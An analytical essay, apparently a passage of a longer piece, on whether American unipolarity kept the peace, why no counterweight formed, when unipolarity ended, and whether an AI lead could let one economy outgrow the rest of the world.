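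The sudden fall is probably the best statistical evidence in Wohlforth's favour, because it came just as unipolarity began. Braumoeller puts more weight on international orders, groups of states that share rules and institutions. He thinks these orders mostly keep the peace among their members but make war with outsiders more likely (Mershon Center, *What's preventing the next world war?*, 2019). According to a review of his book in Law & Liberty, he finds the most peace when a single order prevails, as it did after the Cold War. This is close to Wohlforth's view, but it attributes the peace more to the order than to the amount of power behind it.

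A fall in the number of conflicts is also less reassuring if any of them can grow. Braumoeller calculates that, at a rate of 50 wars per century, there is about a 13 percent chance that a war in the next hundred years will kill more than 1 percent of the world's population in battle. Clauset, Walter and colleagues find that very large civil wars tend to de-escalate, but that wars between states remain at risk of escalating further.

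### Other explanations for the peace

Of the rival explanations, nuclear weapons best fit the timing, since they arrived just as the great-power wars stopped. They help explain why Washington and Moscow avoided fighting each other during the Cold War and over Ukraine. They may also explain why India and Pakistan stopped fighting early. But they do little to explain peace between countries without them, and Russia's arsenal probably made it easier to invade Ukraine, because it discouraged other countries from joining the defence.

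Reiter emphasises democracy, trade and international organisations. He thinks, for example, that the growth of trade in the 1990s helped to reduce conflict between China and Taiwan. These factors could plausibly explain peace in Western Europe, but the United States is a problem for the argument about democracy. Monteiro finds it puzzling that a democratic superpower, in a world with more democracies than ever, spent so much of its time at war. Trade doesn't always prevent war either, as Russia invaded Ukraine while supplying much of Europe's gas.

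States may also have become less willing to fight or to accept conquest. An analysis from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, credits a growing aversion to war rather than American power. This would help explain why many strong countries leave weak neighbours alone. But SIPRI now describes the norm against taking territory by force as "under severe strain", citing annexations and occupations in Ukraine, the Middle East and the South China Sea.

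These explanations are hard to separate from American power, because the United States promoted trade and democracy and organised the war that reversed Iraq's conquest of Kuwait. Cato Unbound's *Don't Discount Hegemony* (2011) suggests, without testing the idea, that American dominance might be a deeper cause of the decline in political deaths. Christopher Fettweis argues in *Unipolarity, Hegemony, and the New Peace* that the evidence for such a connection is thin and that the peace should last long after American dominance ends.

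The increase in fighting since 2020 suggests that the peace was less durable than Fettweis thought. It would support Wohlforth only if it happened because the American lead had shrunk or the United States had become less willing to use that lead. Much of the killing in 2025 was in Sudan, where a civil war and the massacre of civilians in the city of El Fasher had little to do with the number of great powers.

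## Why other states did not form a counterweight

If states balance against any rival that threatens to become overwhelmingly powerful, as McCallion (2024) explains in *Grand strategy*, a counterweight to the United States should have formed soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. None appeared for many years, and scholars disagree about whether the other strong states couldn't form one or didn't want to.

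### The predictions and what happened

In 1993 Layne predicted that American dominance would cause new great powers to rise and that the world would be multipolar by 2010. According to Wohlforth and colleagues, Waltz wrote that same year that the world was still bipolar, though in an altered form. He expected it to become multipolar, with Germany and Japan as normal great powers.

By 2000 Waltz accepted that the world was unipolar, but he still expected a new balance of power. In the revised version of his essay in Ikenberry's *America Unrivaled* (2002), he named China, Japan, and the European Union or a German-led coalition as candidates to balance the United States, with Russia a more distant prospect. He doubted that the European Union could act boldly while its foreign policy needed every member's consent. He thought the shift to a new balance had already begun in Asia, where he considered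 Japan closer to great-power status than China and expected its reluctance to build nuclear weapons to fade. He wrote that theory could predict a new balance but not when it would form, because that depended on how governments responded to the pressure on them.

Most of the candidates hardly changed their military spending in the late 1990s. These figures from Wohlforth's chapter in the same volume are in billions of constant 1998 dollars, and those for Russia and China are estimates:

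| State | 1995 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 298 | 281 |
| Russia | 43 | 44 |
| Japan | 37 | 38 |
| Germany | 35 | 33 |
| China | 14 | 23 |

In 2000 the four candidates together spent less than half as much as the United States. Only China's budget grew much, and it started from a low base.

Germany and Japan also kept their American alliances. Russia and China announced a "strategic partnership" and signed a friendship treaty in 2001, but Brooks and Wohlforth point out that neither ever took a serious risk against Washington for the other's sake. The partnership rested mainly on Russian sales of weapons, most of them developed in Soviet times. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Putin quickly sought closer ties with the United States.

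In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), Layne conceded that his and Waltz's early predictions had been wrong. They had overlooked that other strong states had reasons to side with the United States as well as to resist it, and that all four candidates had serious problems at home. They had also missed that opposing an established leader is harder than stopping a rising one. But Layne still thought that their reasoning was sound and that new great powers would emerge, only later than predicted.

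Waltz had a simpler explanation for the delay. Earlier great wars left several great powers, so the losers and the disappointed winners could quickly form a new balance, but the Cold War left only one great power.

### How large a coalition would have to be

If the leader has a share *s* of all the capability in the system, the other states have 1 − *s*, so a coalition needs *s*/(1 − *s*) of their combined capability to match the leader.

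| Leader's share | Share of the rest needed to match it | Share needed if the coalition wastes a fifth of its strength |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43% | 54% |
| 40% | 67% | 83% |
| 50% | 100% | Impossible |

The last column allows for the difficulty of getting separate governments and armies to act as one. If the other states lose a fifth of their combined strength this way, even all of them together cannot match a leader with more than about 44 percent of the total. This is one reason to think, as Wohlforth did, that the threshold for unipolarity lies below one half.

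The allies' share can matter as much as the leader's own. If the leader has 30 percent and its allies have another 20 percent, every remaining state would have to unite to equal them. In 2000 the United States alone outspent the other six powers in Wohlforth's comparison, and four of the six were its allies. The other two, Russia and China, together spent less than a quarter as much as the United States.

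States with enough combined power to balance a superpower may still never form a coalition. Wohlforth argues that states are tempted to let others do the balancing, since its success would make them safer whether or not they contributed. Joining also means giving up some independence to partners they may not trust. Five coalitions against France failed before the sixth defeated Napoleon. Brooks and Wohlforth add that coalitions have stopped states from becoming hegemons, but there is no precedent for subordinate states joining together to topple an established one.

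Layne replies that governments have often put local rivalries aside when one state grew too strong. Britain and Russia competed in Asia and the Near East but fought Napoleon together. Britain joined France and Russia to contain Germany before 1914, and allied with the Soviet Union against Hitler. But these states feared an enemy that was trying to dominate their own continent, and few of them had the same fear of the United States in the 1990s.

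The arithmetic also applies only if a counterweight must match the leader's total strength. A state that only wants to keep the leader's forces away from its coast needs much less, because it can concentrate its forces there while the leader has commitments around the world.

### Whether the other powers needed one

Stephen Walt, in another chapter of Ikenberry's volume, argues that states balance against threats and that power is only one part of a threat. They also consider how close the other state is, how well its forces are suited to attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. In the late 1940s the United States had nearly half of the world's economy and, at first, the only atomic bombs. Yet most of the major powers sided with it against the Soviet Union, which was poorer but closer and more frightening. This is good evidence for Walt's argument, since a theory based on power alone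 would have predicted that they would side with the Soviet Union.

By 2002 Walt thought that many governments resented American power but that no major power seriously feared conquest. America's main enemies were Cuba, Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya and North Korea, whose combined economies were about 2 percent the size of America's. But he warned that missile defences or a reckless use of force could make other states more willing to unite against the United States.

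Walt partly accepts Wohlforth's threshold but is less sure that the United States had passed it, so he puts more weight on American behavior. Wohlforth expected American restraint to have little effect on whether a counterweight formed.

Layne doubts that anyone can separate threat from power when a single state is so far ahead. Three of Walt's four ingredients of threat are closely tied to military strength, and the fourth, intentions, can change with a new government. A state that misjudges a rival in a multipolar world can look for allies against it, but under unipolarity it may find none strong enough to help. Layne concludes that other states should judge the leader by what it can do. This argument gives them good reason to be wary, but makes it harder to explain why Germany and Japan were so comfortable with American power.

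Theorists may also have generalised too much from wars on land. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) examined five centuries of alliances and found that great powers often formed coalitions against dominant states in Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power. As power became more concentrated in the global maritime system, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller. States were also more likely to ally with the leading sea power than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers.

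They therefore are not puzzled by the lack of a coalition against the United States. Their finding partly fits the American case, since the United States was not trying to annex land in Europe or Asia. But Layne points out that it kept forces in Europe, East Asia and the Middle East, so it did not look like a distant naval power from Moscow or Beijing.

Monteiro argues that states have usually formed coalitions to avoid being conquered, but a state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons already has that protection. To stay secure in the long run, it also needs an economy that can maintain its deterrent. Monteiro therefore expects major powers to balance against the unipole only if it tries to block their economic growth. This could explain Russian and Chinese restraint in the 1990s. Germany and Japan had no nuclear weapons of their own and relied on American protection instead.

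Michael Beckley challenged this account in the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, noting that China's defence budget had risen by 170 percent over the previous decade even though Washington was not then trying to stop China's economy from growing. Monteiro stressed that the budget had stayed at about 2 percent of GDP. Beckley answered that the United States had spent only about 1 percent of GDP on defence in the late nineteenth century while pushing other great powers out of the Western Hemisphere. He also argued that China might feel freer to fight a short conventional war if nuclear weapons made a larger one unlikely.

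The four explanations differ most clearly in what they say would produce a counterweight:

| Explanation | Why none formed | What should produce one |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Matching the leader would cost too much | The leader's share of power falls |
| Threat | The leader did not seem dangerous to other major powers | The leader becomes more aggressive or better able to attack them |
| Sea power | The leader wanted markets more than territory | The leader tries to dominate a continent by land |
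| Nuclear security | Major powers could already deter an attack | The leader tries to block their economic growth |

In the 1990s the United States had a huge lead, seemed fairly benign to most major powers, lay across an ocean, and did little to hold back their economies. All four explanations therefore predict that no counterweight would form, so we can't use that decade to determine which is right.

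### Resistance short of an alliance

Perhaps other states did balance, but in ways that military budgets and alliance treaties don't show. Pape describes one of these, soft balancing, and the best-known example is the 2003 dispute over Iraq. France, Germany and Russia opposed a new Security Council resolution to authorise the invasion, and Turkey refused to let American ground troops attack from its territory. The United States lost a northern invasion route and much of its diplomatic cover, but it still invaded.

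Layne proposes another category, "leash-slipping", and offers three cases of it. A state slips the leash when it builds up its military power so that it can act independently of the leader, even though it does not expect the leader to attack.

From 1945 to 1948, Britain tried to create a "third force" with Western Europe and the Commonwealth that could stand up to both the United States and the Soviet Union, but Britain was too weak to succeed. But Prime Minister Clement Attlee later said Britain built its atomic bomb partly to avoid being "wholly in [the Americans'] hands".

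In the early 1960s, President de Gaulle built a French nuclear force and tried to make a Franco-German alliance the core of an independent Western Europe. The Kennedy administration pressed West Germany to choose between France and the United States, and West Germany chose the United States.

Layne's third case is the European Union's attempt to develop its own defence policy. In 2000 the EU planned a rapid reaction force of 60,000 troops. The American defence secretary warned that NATO could become a "relic of the past" if the EU built a separate defence capability. In April 2003, as the invasion of Iraq was ending, France, Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg met to plan a European military headquarters. President Chirac described the aim as a pole of power that could balance the United States.

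The three cases show that allies can want more independence from a leader that protects them. They are weaker evidence about unipolarity, because two come from the Cold War. Britain and France also sought status and influence, which they might have wanted regardless of how many great powers there were.

Critics of soft balancing say it gives a new name to ordinary diplomacy. In 2002 Wohlforth thought the supposed coalitions against Washington were ways to coordinate regional policy, bargain for concessions, or gain prestige with little effort. Layne reports that the political scientists Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander think the other major powers could have balanced against the United States but had no reason to, because it directed its hostility at terrorists and "rogue states".

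France and Germany could have opposed the Iraq war because they thought it unnecessary or dangerous, so their opposition alone does not show that they were balancing against the United States. If their main aim had been to limit American power, they should have obstructed the United States on other matters too, but German troops were then serving in Afghanistan in a mission that helped the United States. The planned headquarters is better evidence of balancing, since it would have outlasted the dispute, but it did not lead to a European force that could rival the American one.

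We would want to see states spend much more on arms or accept real risks for one another before concluding that a counterweight was forming.

### Dominance and balance in other eras

Waltz supported his prediction with European history, in which coalitions defeated one would-be hegemon after another. *The Balance of Power in World History*, a 2007 collection edited by Stuart Kaufman, Richard Little and Wohlforth, covers ancient and modern systems of states, including several outside Europe. It finds that lasting dominance by one state was about as common as a balance of power.

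In ancient China, for example, the state of Qin had six main rivals, which repeatedly failed to hold an alliance together. Qin conquered the last of them in 221 BC. The rivals faced destruction, so they had much stronger reasons to unite than Germany or Japan had in the 1990s.

This history weakens Waltz's claim that a balance always returns. It also makes the lack of a counterweight less reassuring, because states may fail to unite against a leader even when they are terrified of it. It offers little evidence about how long a leader like the United States can last, because ancient conquerors often absorbed their rivals, while America's rivals remained free to grow.

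### Whether the counterweight came late

In 2006 Layne suggested that China's rise might be gradually fulfilling his 1993 prediction. He thought China was "prebalancing", which means closing the economic and technological gap before starting an arms race. A rising state has good reason to do this if it fears that the leading state might attack it while it is still weak.

On this reading, Waltz and Layne were right that other states would balance against the United States, but it took longer than they expected. China first had to become wealthy enough to compete, and then it built forces that could threaten American ships and bases in the western Pacific. By 2015, according to Beckley, it had also declared an air defence zone over the East China Sea and occupied disputed features in the South China Sea. He argues that weakening American influence in Asia and balancing American power globally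 are overlapping aims.

The other reading is that China would have armed anyway. Its rapid growth began with economic reforms in the late 1970s, when the world was still bipolar, and countries with large economies usually build large armed forces. It also has disputes with Taiwan and several neighbours that would exist without American primacy. Its military budget stays near 2 percent of GDP, which does not suggest that it is making great sacrifices to catch up. But prebalancing would produce a similar budget, so the budget doesn't show which reading is right.

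Chinese behaviour probably involves some of both. The United States is the main obstacle to China's aims in Taiwan and the western Pacific, so Beijing has a strong reason to prepare against American forces. This is regional balancing, but it gives less support to the claim that unipolarity created a new great power, since China's economic growth had other causes.

Russia's alignment with China is harder to explain by geography, since the two countries share a long border and Russia might be expected to fear China more than the United States. The alignment fits Walt's view that perceived intentions matter as well as distance, because Russian leaders have long objected to NATO's expansion and to American missile defences. But Western sanctions after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine also left it with few other large trading partners, so some of the alignment may reflect dependence on China.

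In February 2022 China and Russia announced a friendship with "no limits", but they did not promise to defend each other. Neither fought for Venezuela or Iran when the United States attacked them in 2026. The partnership is deeper than the one Brooks and Wohlforth dismissed in 2002, and it may help China and Russia resist American pressure in their own regions. But it is still far from an alliance whose members would fight the United States for each other.

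Germany and Japan are the cases hardest to reconcile with the view that the prediction has come true late. Waltz expected both to become great powers in their own right, and both had the money and technology to try. They have increased their military spending in recent years, but they remain American allies and are arming mainly because they fear Russia and China.

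## When American unipolarity ended, if it has

If China has been building a counterweight, the United States may no longer be the only great power. Some scholars date the end of unipolarity to as early as 2008, and others think it hasn't ended. Scholars mostly agree that China has grown enormously, but they disagree about which resources count and how close to the leader a state must come to be a great power too.

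### How far ahead the United States is

The International Monetary Fund expects American output of $32.6 trillion and Chinese output of $21.6 trillion in 2026 at market exchange rates, according to Visual Capitalist's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). Purchasing power parity values the same goods at the same prices in both countries. On that basis, China's economy was a third larger than America's in 2025, at $41.2 trillion to $30.8 trillion, according to DCReport's *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead*. Parity is a better measure of what a government can get at home, such as soldiers and shipyard workers, while market rates matter more for what it buys abroad.

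Both figures include output that a country needs to feed, house and police its people. Michael Beckley argues that power depends on what is left after these costs, which are larger in a country with more people. The costs are hard to measure directly, so he makes a rough estimate of what is left by multiplying GDP by GDP per person. China has about 4.1 times as many people as the United States, so if its GDP is *r* times America's, its score is *r*²/4.1 times America's. China scores 44 percent of the American level at purchasing power parity, where *r* is 1.34, but only 11 percent at market exchange rates.

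Nineteenth-century China shows why Beckley makes this adjustment. It had a larger economy than Britain for most of the century, but its people consumed most of what they produced, and Britain defeated it in both Opium Wars. But the formula can also lower a state's score when it gains useful territory. A state with ten people who produce one unit each scores 10. If it gains a province where ten more people produce two units in total, its score falls to 7.2, even if the province feeds itself and supplies soldiers.

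The United States had $954 billion in military spending in 2025, 2.8 times China's estimated $336 billion, according to SIPRI (2026). The ratio was 3.2 in 2024. It fell because Chinese spending rose by 7.4 percent in 2025 while American spending fell by 7.5 percent, mainly because the United States cut military aid to other countries, which SIPRI counts as the donor's spending.

In 2000, the United States accounted for 55 percent of military spending among the seven powers that Wohlforth compared, and by SIPRI's figures it still accounted for 53 percent in 2025. But in 2000 no other state spent more than about a fifth as much as the United States, and China now spends more than a third as much. The gap that Wohlforth thought would discourage a challenge has narrowed. China also spends only 1.7 percent of its GDP on its military, compared with 3.1 percent in the United States, and at the American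 rate it would spend about $610 billion.

The American lead is wider in technology. Brooks and Wohlforth, in *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), report that American firms earned 53 percent of the world's high-tech profits and Chinese firms 6 percent. The United States also received about ten times as much as China for the use of its intellectual property, although Chinese receipts grew from less than $1 billion in 2014 to almost $12 billion in 2021. These figures are a better measure of who owns valuable technology than of who could manufacture weapons in a long war, since an American firm can earn most of the profit on a phone that Chinese workers assemble.

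The United States is also far ahead in its ability to fight around the world. Brooks and Wohlforth counted 13 kinds of equipment that give it control of the open sea, the air and space, including aircraft carriers, transport planes and satellites. China had less than a fifth of the American level in eight of them. It had more than a third only in military satellites and in cruisers and destroyers.

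| Measure | United States | China | China relative to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP at market exchange rates, 2026 | $32.6 trillion | $21.6 trillion | 66% |
| GDP at purchasing power parity, 2025 | $30.8 trillion | $41.2 trillion | 134% |
| GDP × GDP per person, at parity, 2025 | – | – | 44% |
| Military spending, 2025 | $954 billion | $336 billion | 35% |
| Share of high-tech profits, as of 2023 | 53% | 6% | 11% |
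| Nuclear-powered submarines, as of 2023 | 68 | 12 | 18% |

China still lacks the reach beyond its own region that Monteiro requires of a great power, so the world is unipolar by his definition. But China easily qualifies as a great power under Layne's definition.

### Four possible dates

Layne argued in 2012 that the 2008 financial crisis marked the end of unipolarity. The crisis added to American debts and made commitments abroad harder to afford, while China kept growing and soon passed Japan as the world's second-largest economy. But at market exchange rates China's economy was still only about a third the size of America's, and Chinese forces could do little far from their own coast.

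The case for a date between 2014 and 2017 is stronger. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, China was building artificial islands in the South China Sea, and its economy overtook America's at purchasing power parity. In late 2017 the first Trump administration declared in its National Security Strategy that great-power competition had returned.

Toft (2025), in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, places the shift to two great powers in the late 2010s. He uses a method developed by the political scientist Jennifer Lind. She took the states that scholars agree were great powers in the past, compared their economies and armed forces with those of the leading state of their time, and used the results to set a threshold for today. China passes it comfortably, but Russia falls short, with about a fifth of America's GDP and less than a tenth of its military spending. Lind (2025), in *The Multipolar Mirage*,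 describes the United States and China as the world's only great powers.

This method avoids inventing a definition, but it sets a fairly low standard because the accepted list of past great powers includes weak ones such as Austria-Hungary. China would meet a higher standard for total output but not for global military reach.

Others date the end to 2022, when Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine convinced many people that the United States could no longer enforce the order it had built. The invasion was a serious failure of deterrence but is weak evidence that power had shifted. Russia struggled against a country whose prewar output was about a tenth of its own, and Brooks and Wohlforth point out that it was fighting for influence it believed it already had in the 1990s.

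### The exchange of 2023

The fourth answer is that unipolarity has not ended. Brooks and Wohlforth argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that the world was "neither bipolar nor multipolar". They rejected multipolarity because no third state came close to the United States or China, and bipolarity because they thought China would need a long time to catch up.

Before 1914 Germany could quickly build a fleet that matched Britain's in quality, because states could easily copy one another's technology. Modern weapons are much harder to copy, and America and its allies hold much of the technology that goes into them. The Soviet Union did become a military peer, but it had armies in the middle of Europe and spent more than a tenth of its GDP on defence throughout the Cold War. China has neither advantage, and Brooks and Wohlforth expect it to need decades to match America's global forces.

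They also took weak balancing as a sign that unipolarity had survived. China and Russia could each resist the United States in their own regions, but even together they could not balance it globally.

Brooks and Wohlforth accepted that the American lead had narrowed. They called the result "partial unipolarity", in which rivals are more willing to risk American enmity and the United States depends more on its allies. They thought a war over Taiwan was possible, but that China would gain little power from winning it. Taiwan's economy is less than 5 percent the size of China's, whereas the French economy that Germany captured in 1940 was about half the size of Germany's.

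Joshua Shifrinson, another political scientist, replied in *The End of the American Era* that their own indicators supported the opposite conclusion. He objected mainly to requiring a second great power to be roughly equal to the first. Historians count Austria-Hungary, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union as great powers, though all were much weaker than the strongest state of their day. In his view, a state qualifies if it can influence the other leading states' calculations in peacetime and put up a serious fight against them in war.

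Such a state does not need the best technology. Russia was backward by the standards of 1914, and the Soviet Union never matched the United States overall. Shifrinson thinks China only needs to produce enough equipment that is "good enough", and he doubts that America's technological lead would decide a war between the two countries.

Shifrinson also thinks the existence of balancing matters more than its intensity. American officials worried that they could no longer meet their commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at once, and they were recruiting India and Japan against China. He argues that a sole great power would not need to recruit other states in this way.

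Shifrinson is right that great powers have rarely been equals. But his threshold for great-power status may be too low, since he gives even India and Japan extra credit for geography and for actual or potential nuclear weapons. Russia had thousands of nuclear weapons in 1995, and giving it similar credit could make it hard to call the world unipolar even then. American efforts to recruit partners are also ambiguous evidence, because a sole great power might want help containing a state that could soon become the second.

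In Wohlforth's theory, unipolarity explains the lack of a counterweight. When Brooks and Wohlforth use that lack as evidence that the world is unipolar, they can't also use it to test the theory.

The regional balance may matter more for peace than whether the world is still called unipolar. China might hope to win a short war near Taiwan, even though it still can't hope to win a worldwide contest with the United States. Brooks and Wohlforth doubt that China could protect an invasion fleet across more than 100 miles of water, but they agree that in the 1990s it was too weak for anyone to worry about an attack.

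### The argument after Venezuela and Iran

The Indian scholar C. Raja Mohan argued in *The Multipolar Delusion* (February 2026) that the world still had one pole. When Trump imposed tariffs on almost everyone in 2025, the European Union accepted his terms with little protest, Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States, and South Korea promised $300 billion. Only China retaliated effectively, by restricting exports of rare-earth elements that American manufacturers need, and even China could not get many American technology sanctions lifted. China and Russia condemned the capture of Maduro but did nothing to reverse it.

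Mohan adds that talk of multipolarity has made the United States more aggressive. If other powers are expected to look after themselves, Washington can stop supporting international order while keeping the strength to do as it likes.

His definition of a pole fits this argument awkwardly. He requires a pole to anchor alliances and provide public goods, such as open sea lanes, that other countries can also use. Yet he describes a United States that has shed those responsibilities. If it stopped providing public goods altogether, the world would have no poles by his definition, even if American forces were as strong as before.

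Mohan thought Trump had avoided quagmires by choosing narrow aims, though he conceded that a quagmire could restrain the United States. Eleven days after his essay appeared, the United States and Israel began their second war with Iran, and many later assessments treat that war as a turning point. In *After Beijing, the World Looks Different*, the political scientist Robert Pape calls it the first conflict of the "post-American era".

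Phillips O'Brien, a professor of strategic studies at the University of St Andrews, made a similar argument in *The Atlantic* in September. According to Lenta.ru, a Russian news site, he wrote that all of America's might had not been enough to defeat Iran, and that American forces could not defend some of their key sites even against a less advanced enemy. According to a commentary from Aarhus University, O'Brien has also argued that the United States would probably lose a long war with China in the near future.

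In January 2026, Robert Kagan, a historian at the Brookings Institution, wrote in *America vs. the World* that the American order was over because the United States no longer wished to uphold it, and he denied that the country had lost the material ability to do so (Kagan, 2026). By July he was less sure, and told Czin and Hass (2026), in *Will China replace America on the world stage?*, that the United States might also be unable to guarantee international waterways. He said it had dominated the world "right up until recently", and he expected Japan, and probably Germany, to join the great powers.

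*The Unipolar Delusion* (Gvalia and Lebanidze, 2026), published in *Internationale Politik Quarterly*, argues that unipolarity is over but that American leaders still act as if they could fight in several regions without serious trade-offs. During the Iran war, Washington moved missile defences from South Korea to the Gulf and used up cruise missiles it had set aside for a war in the Pacific.

### Having power and getting results

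Many of these pieces combine the claim that the United States has lost its lead in capability with the claim that it can't turn its lead into the results it wants. The Ideas Letter's *Power without Ideology*, for example, treats the lack of strategic victories in Afghanistan, Iraq, Libya and Iran as evidence that American military power has declined. But the United States invaded Afghanistan and Iraq when its lead was near its peak. Gvalia and Lebanidze themselves say that military superiority did not reliably produce political control even in the unipolar era, so its failure to do so in Iran cannot show that the era has ended.

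O'Brien's argument contains both claims. Failing to defeat Iran is a poor result, and it partly reflects how much the United States was willing to risk. Brookings' *Has the US lost the Iran war?* (2026) estimates that securing the Strait of Hormuz would take thousands of American troops along the Iranian coast. The United States might have the power to send them even if it chooses not to.

The failure to protect American bases is evidence about capability. Talmadge and Karlin (2026) argue in *The end of the American way of war?* that the war undermined the belief that American forward bases and surface ships are safe from attack. The United States relies on those bases and ships to fight far from home, and China has many more missiles than Iran. If the bases and ships are this vulnerable, Brooks and Wohlforth's count of ships and aircraft overstates what American forces could do near a well-armed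 enemy. The count would still be a fair guide to how much further America can reach than China, because China's ships would face similar dangers far from home.

Poor results in war can also change what rivals believe, as Napoleon's did in Spain and Russia. The war with Iran might make China more confident about Taiwan, even if American and Chinese resources have hardly changed. But Napoleon lost most of his army in Russia, while the United States mainly has to replace munitions and repair bases.

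### How the forecasts of the 1990s turned out

Krauthammer's phrase "unipolar moment" makes his forecast sound shorter than it was. He expected other powers to equal the United States in perhaps another generation. How well he and the others did depends on when unipolarity ended:

| Forecast | Ended about 2008 | Ended about 2017 | Has not ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krauthammer, 1990: equals in perhaps a generation | Slightly too long | About right | Too short |
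| Layne, 1993: multipolar by 2010 | Right about the timing | Too early | Wrong |
| Waltz, 1993 and 2000: unipolarity will not last, no firm date | Broadly right | Right, but slower than he implied | Not yet borne out |
| Wohlforth, 1999: durable for many decades | Wrong | Wrong | Right so far |

Layne and Waltz were less accurate about what would replace unipolarity. They expected several new great powers, but by Lind's count only China has become one. Germany and Japan still depend on American protection.

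Wohlforth also forecast, more specifically, that no state would rival the United States in any element of power for many decades. China overtook the United States in total output at purchasing power parity in less than twenty years. In 2023 he and Brooks conceded that the United States no longer clearly led on every measure. His forecast has held up much better for global military power, where China remains far behind 27 years later.

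Krauthammer's forecast looks most accurate if unipolarity ended in the late 2010s, which is also the best-supported date for the arrival of a second great power. But "perhaps another generation" is vague enough to roughly fit a wide range of dates.

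## Whether AI could let one economy outgrow all the others

The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output at market exchange rates. If AI raised that share to 70 or 90 percent, whether China had qualified as a great power in 2017 would hardly matter. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that the country that leads in AI might reach such a share without attacking anyone. Forethought is a research group that studies how advanced AI could change the world. Davidson calls the essay speculative. It covers only the economics, leaving aside military routes to dominance and the possibility that other countries would use force to stop a leader from pulling ahead.

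### How a lead can widen by itself

Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, which means by about the same percentage every year. If one country's economy is twice as large as another's and both grow at 3 percent a year, it will still be twice as large in a hundred years.

One thing that holds growth back is the supply of workers. A country can spend its output on more machines, but it can't buy more people to run them. If AI and robots could do all the work that people do, it could buy workers too. They would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers, and some of them would do research that made the rest more productive. Davidson thinks growth would then become superexponential, with the growth rate itself rising over time. He illustrates this with an equation:

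*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k*·*Y*₀·*t*)

*Y*₀ is the size of the economy at the start, *Y*(*t*) is its size after *t* years, and *k* sets how strongly size speeds up growth. The equation implies that an economy of size *Y* grows at a rate of *k* × *Y*, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. Suppose *k* is 0.01 and two economies start at sizes 2 and 1:

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
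|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 98% |

Both economies follow the same path, but the smaller one is 50 years behind. The lag matters little at first, when the larger economy grows 2 percent a year and the smaller one 1 percent. By year 49, the larger one is growing 100 percent a year, while the smaller one is still growing less than 2 percent.

The model breaks down at year 50, because the denominator reaches zero and the larger economy becomes infinite. A real economy would run short of energy, materials or new ideas well before then. The equation illustrates how a lead can widen but doesn't predict when it would.

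Growth would have to become very fast for one country to end up with nearly everything. In a footnote, Davidson considers a leader that is 50 percent larger than its rival, which puts it about 14 years ahead at today's 3 percent growth. If both economies eventually double every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, which makes the leader 128 times as large.

The equation doesn't clearly favour either the United States or China, because the US economy is larger at market exchange rates and China's is larger at purchasing power parity. Neither measure captures very well how many chips, robots and power stations a country's output can pay for, which is what matters here.

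Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much, as Davidson acknowledges. A common reason is that the work AI can't do will hold back the rest. Suppose AI does 80 percent of an economy's work instantly and people do the other 20 percent at the old speed. Output can then rise fivefold at most, and after that it can grow only as fast as the human part does. The leading economy would get a one-time gain, after which its lead would stop widening.

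Productivity gains like today's would have little effect on an economy's relative size. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, cite 2023 research that found a 14 percent gain from the AI tools of the time. If everyone in America became 14 percent more productive and nobody abroad did, the American share of world output would rise from 25 to about 27.5 percent. AI can do far more now than it could in 2023, but Davidson's argument depends on machines taking over physical work as well as office work.

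### Why the leader would need half the world

The two-economy example assumes that countries grow alone. Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade, so larger trading blocs, rather than larger countries, should grow faster. The United States has about 25 percent of world output. If we treat the rest of the world as one bloc, put sizes of 1 and 3 into his equation and keep *k* at 0.01, the American share falls below 5 percent by year 30. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

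Davidson doubts that the United States could raise its share of world output above half by bargaining. If it refused to trade, its economy would shrink relative to the others, so it could not demand much better terms than they could.

He thinks an AI lead might get it there instead. During the Industrial Revolution, he writes, Britain's share of world output grew eightfold, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. His footnotes put the American economy at a third the size of the rest of the world's. If it grew eightfold relative to the others, the ratio would be 8 to 3, or roughly 73 percent of world output. By the same calculation, China's share would rise from 20 percent to two-thirds.

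Britain's rise from 1 percent of world output in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900 is weaker evidence than it looks. More than half of that period passed before Britain had steam-powered factories, so the eightfold rise includes a lot of growth that had nothing to do with industrial machinery. Britain also started from such a small share that a large multiple was easier to reach, and it never came near half of the world's output. But the United States would not need an eightfold rise, because it would reach 50 percent if its output tripled relative to everyone else's.

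A bloc might already be large enough. Davidson adds up the shares of world output of the United States (25 percent), the European Union (15), Japan (4), Britain (3), Canada (2) and Australia (1.5) and gets 50.5 percent. South Korea and Taiwan would add a little more. This majority is very thin, however, and depends on measuring output at market exchange rates. If the European Union refused to join, the bloc would have about 35 percent, and the argument would favour the countries it had tried to exclude.

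Even a country with more than half of world output would depend on foreign suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and if the American government cut off trade, the country would have to learn to build them itself. Davidson suggests that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of what was left, and if its economy was doubling every year, it would soon recover. He thinks a gradual separation is more likely, or a trade deal that reflects the leader's ability to do without trade.

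This answer works only if the break hurts both sides about equally. Suppose the leader has 60 percent of world output and loses two-thirds of its production, while the other countries lose only half of theirs. Each side then produces 20 percent of the original world output, and the leader no longer has a majority. The other countries might well lose less, since together they have more factories and mines and a wider range of suppliers.

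### Copying the leader

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. A country at the frontier has to make discoveries, while the countries behind it can copy them. Partly for this reason, Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades.

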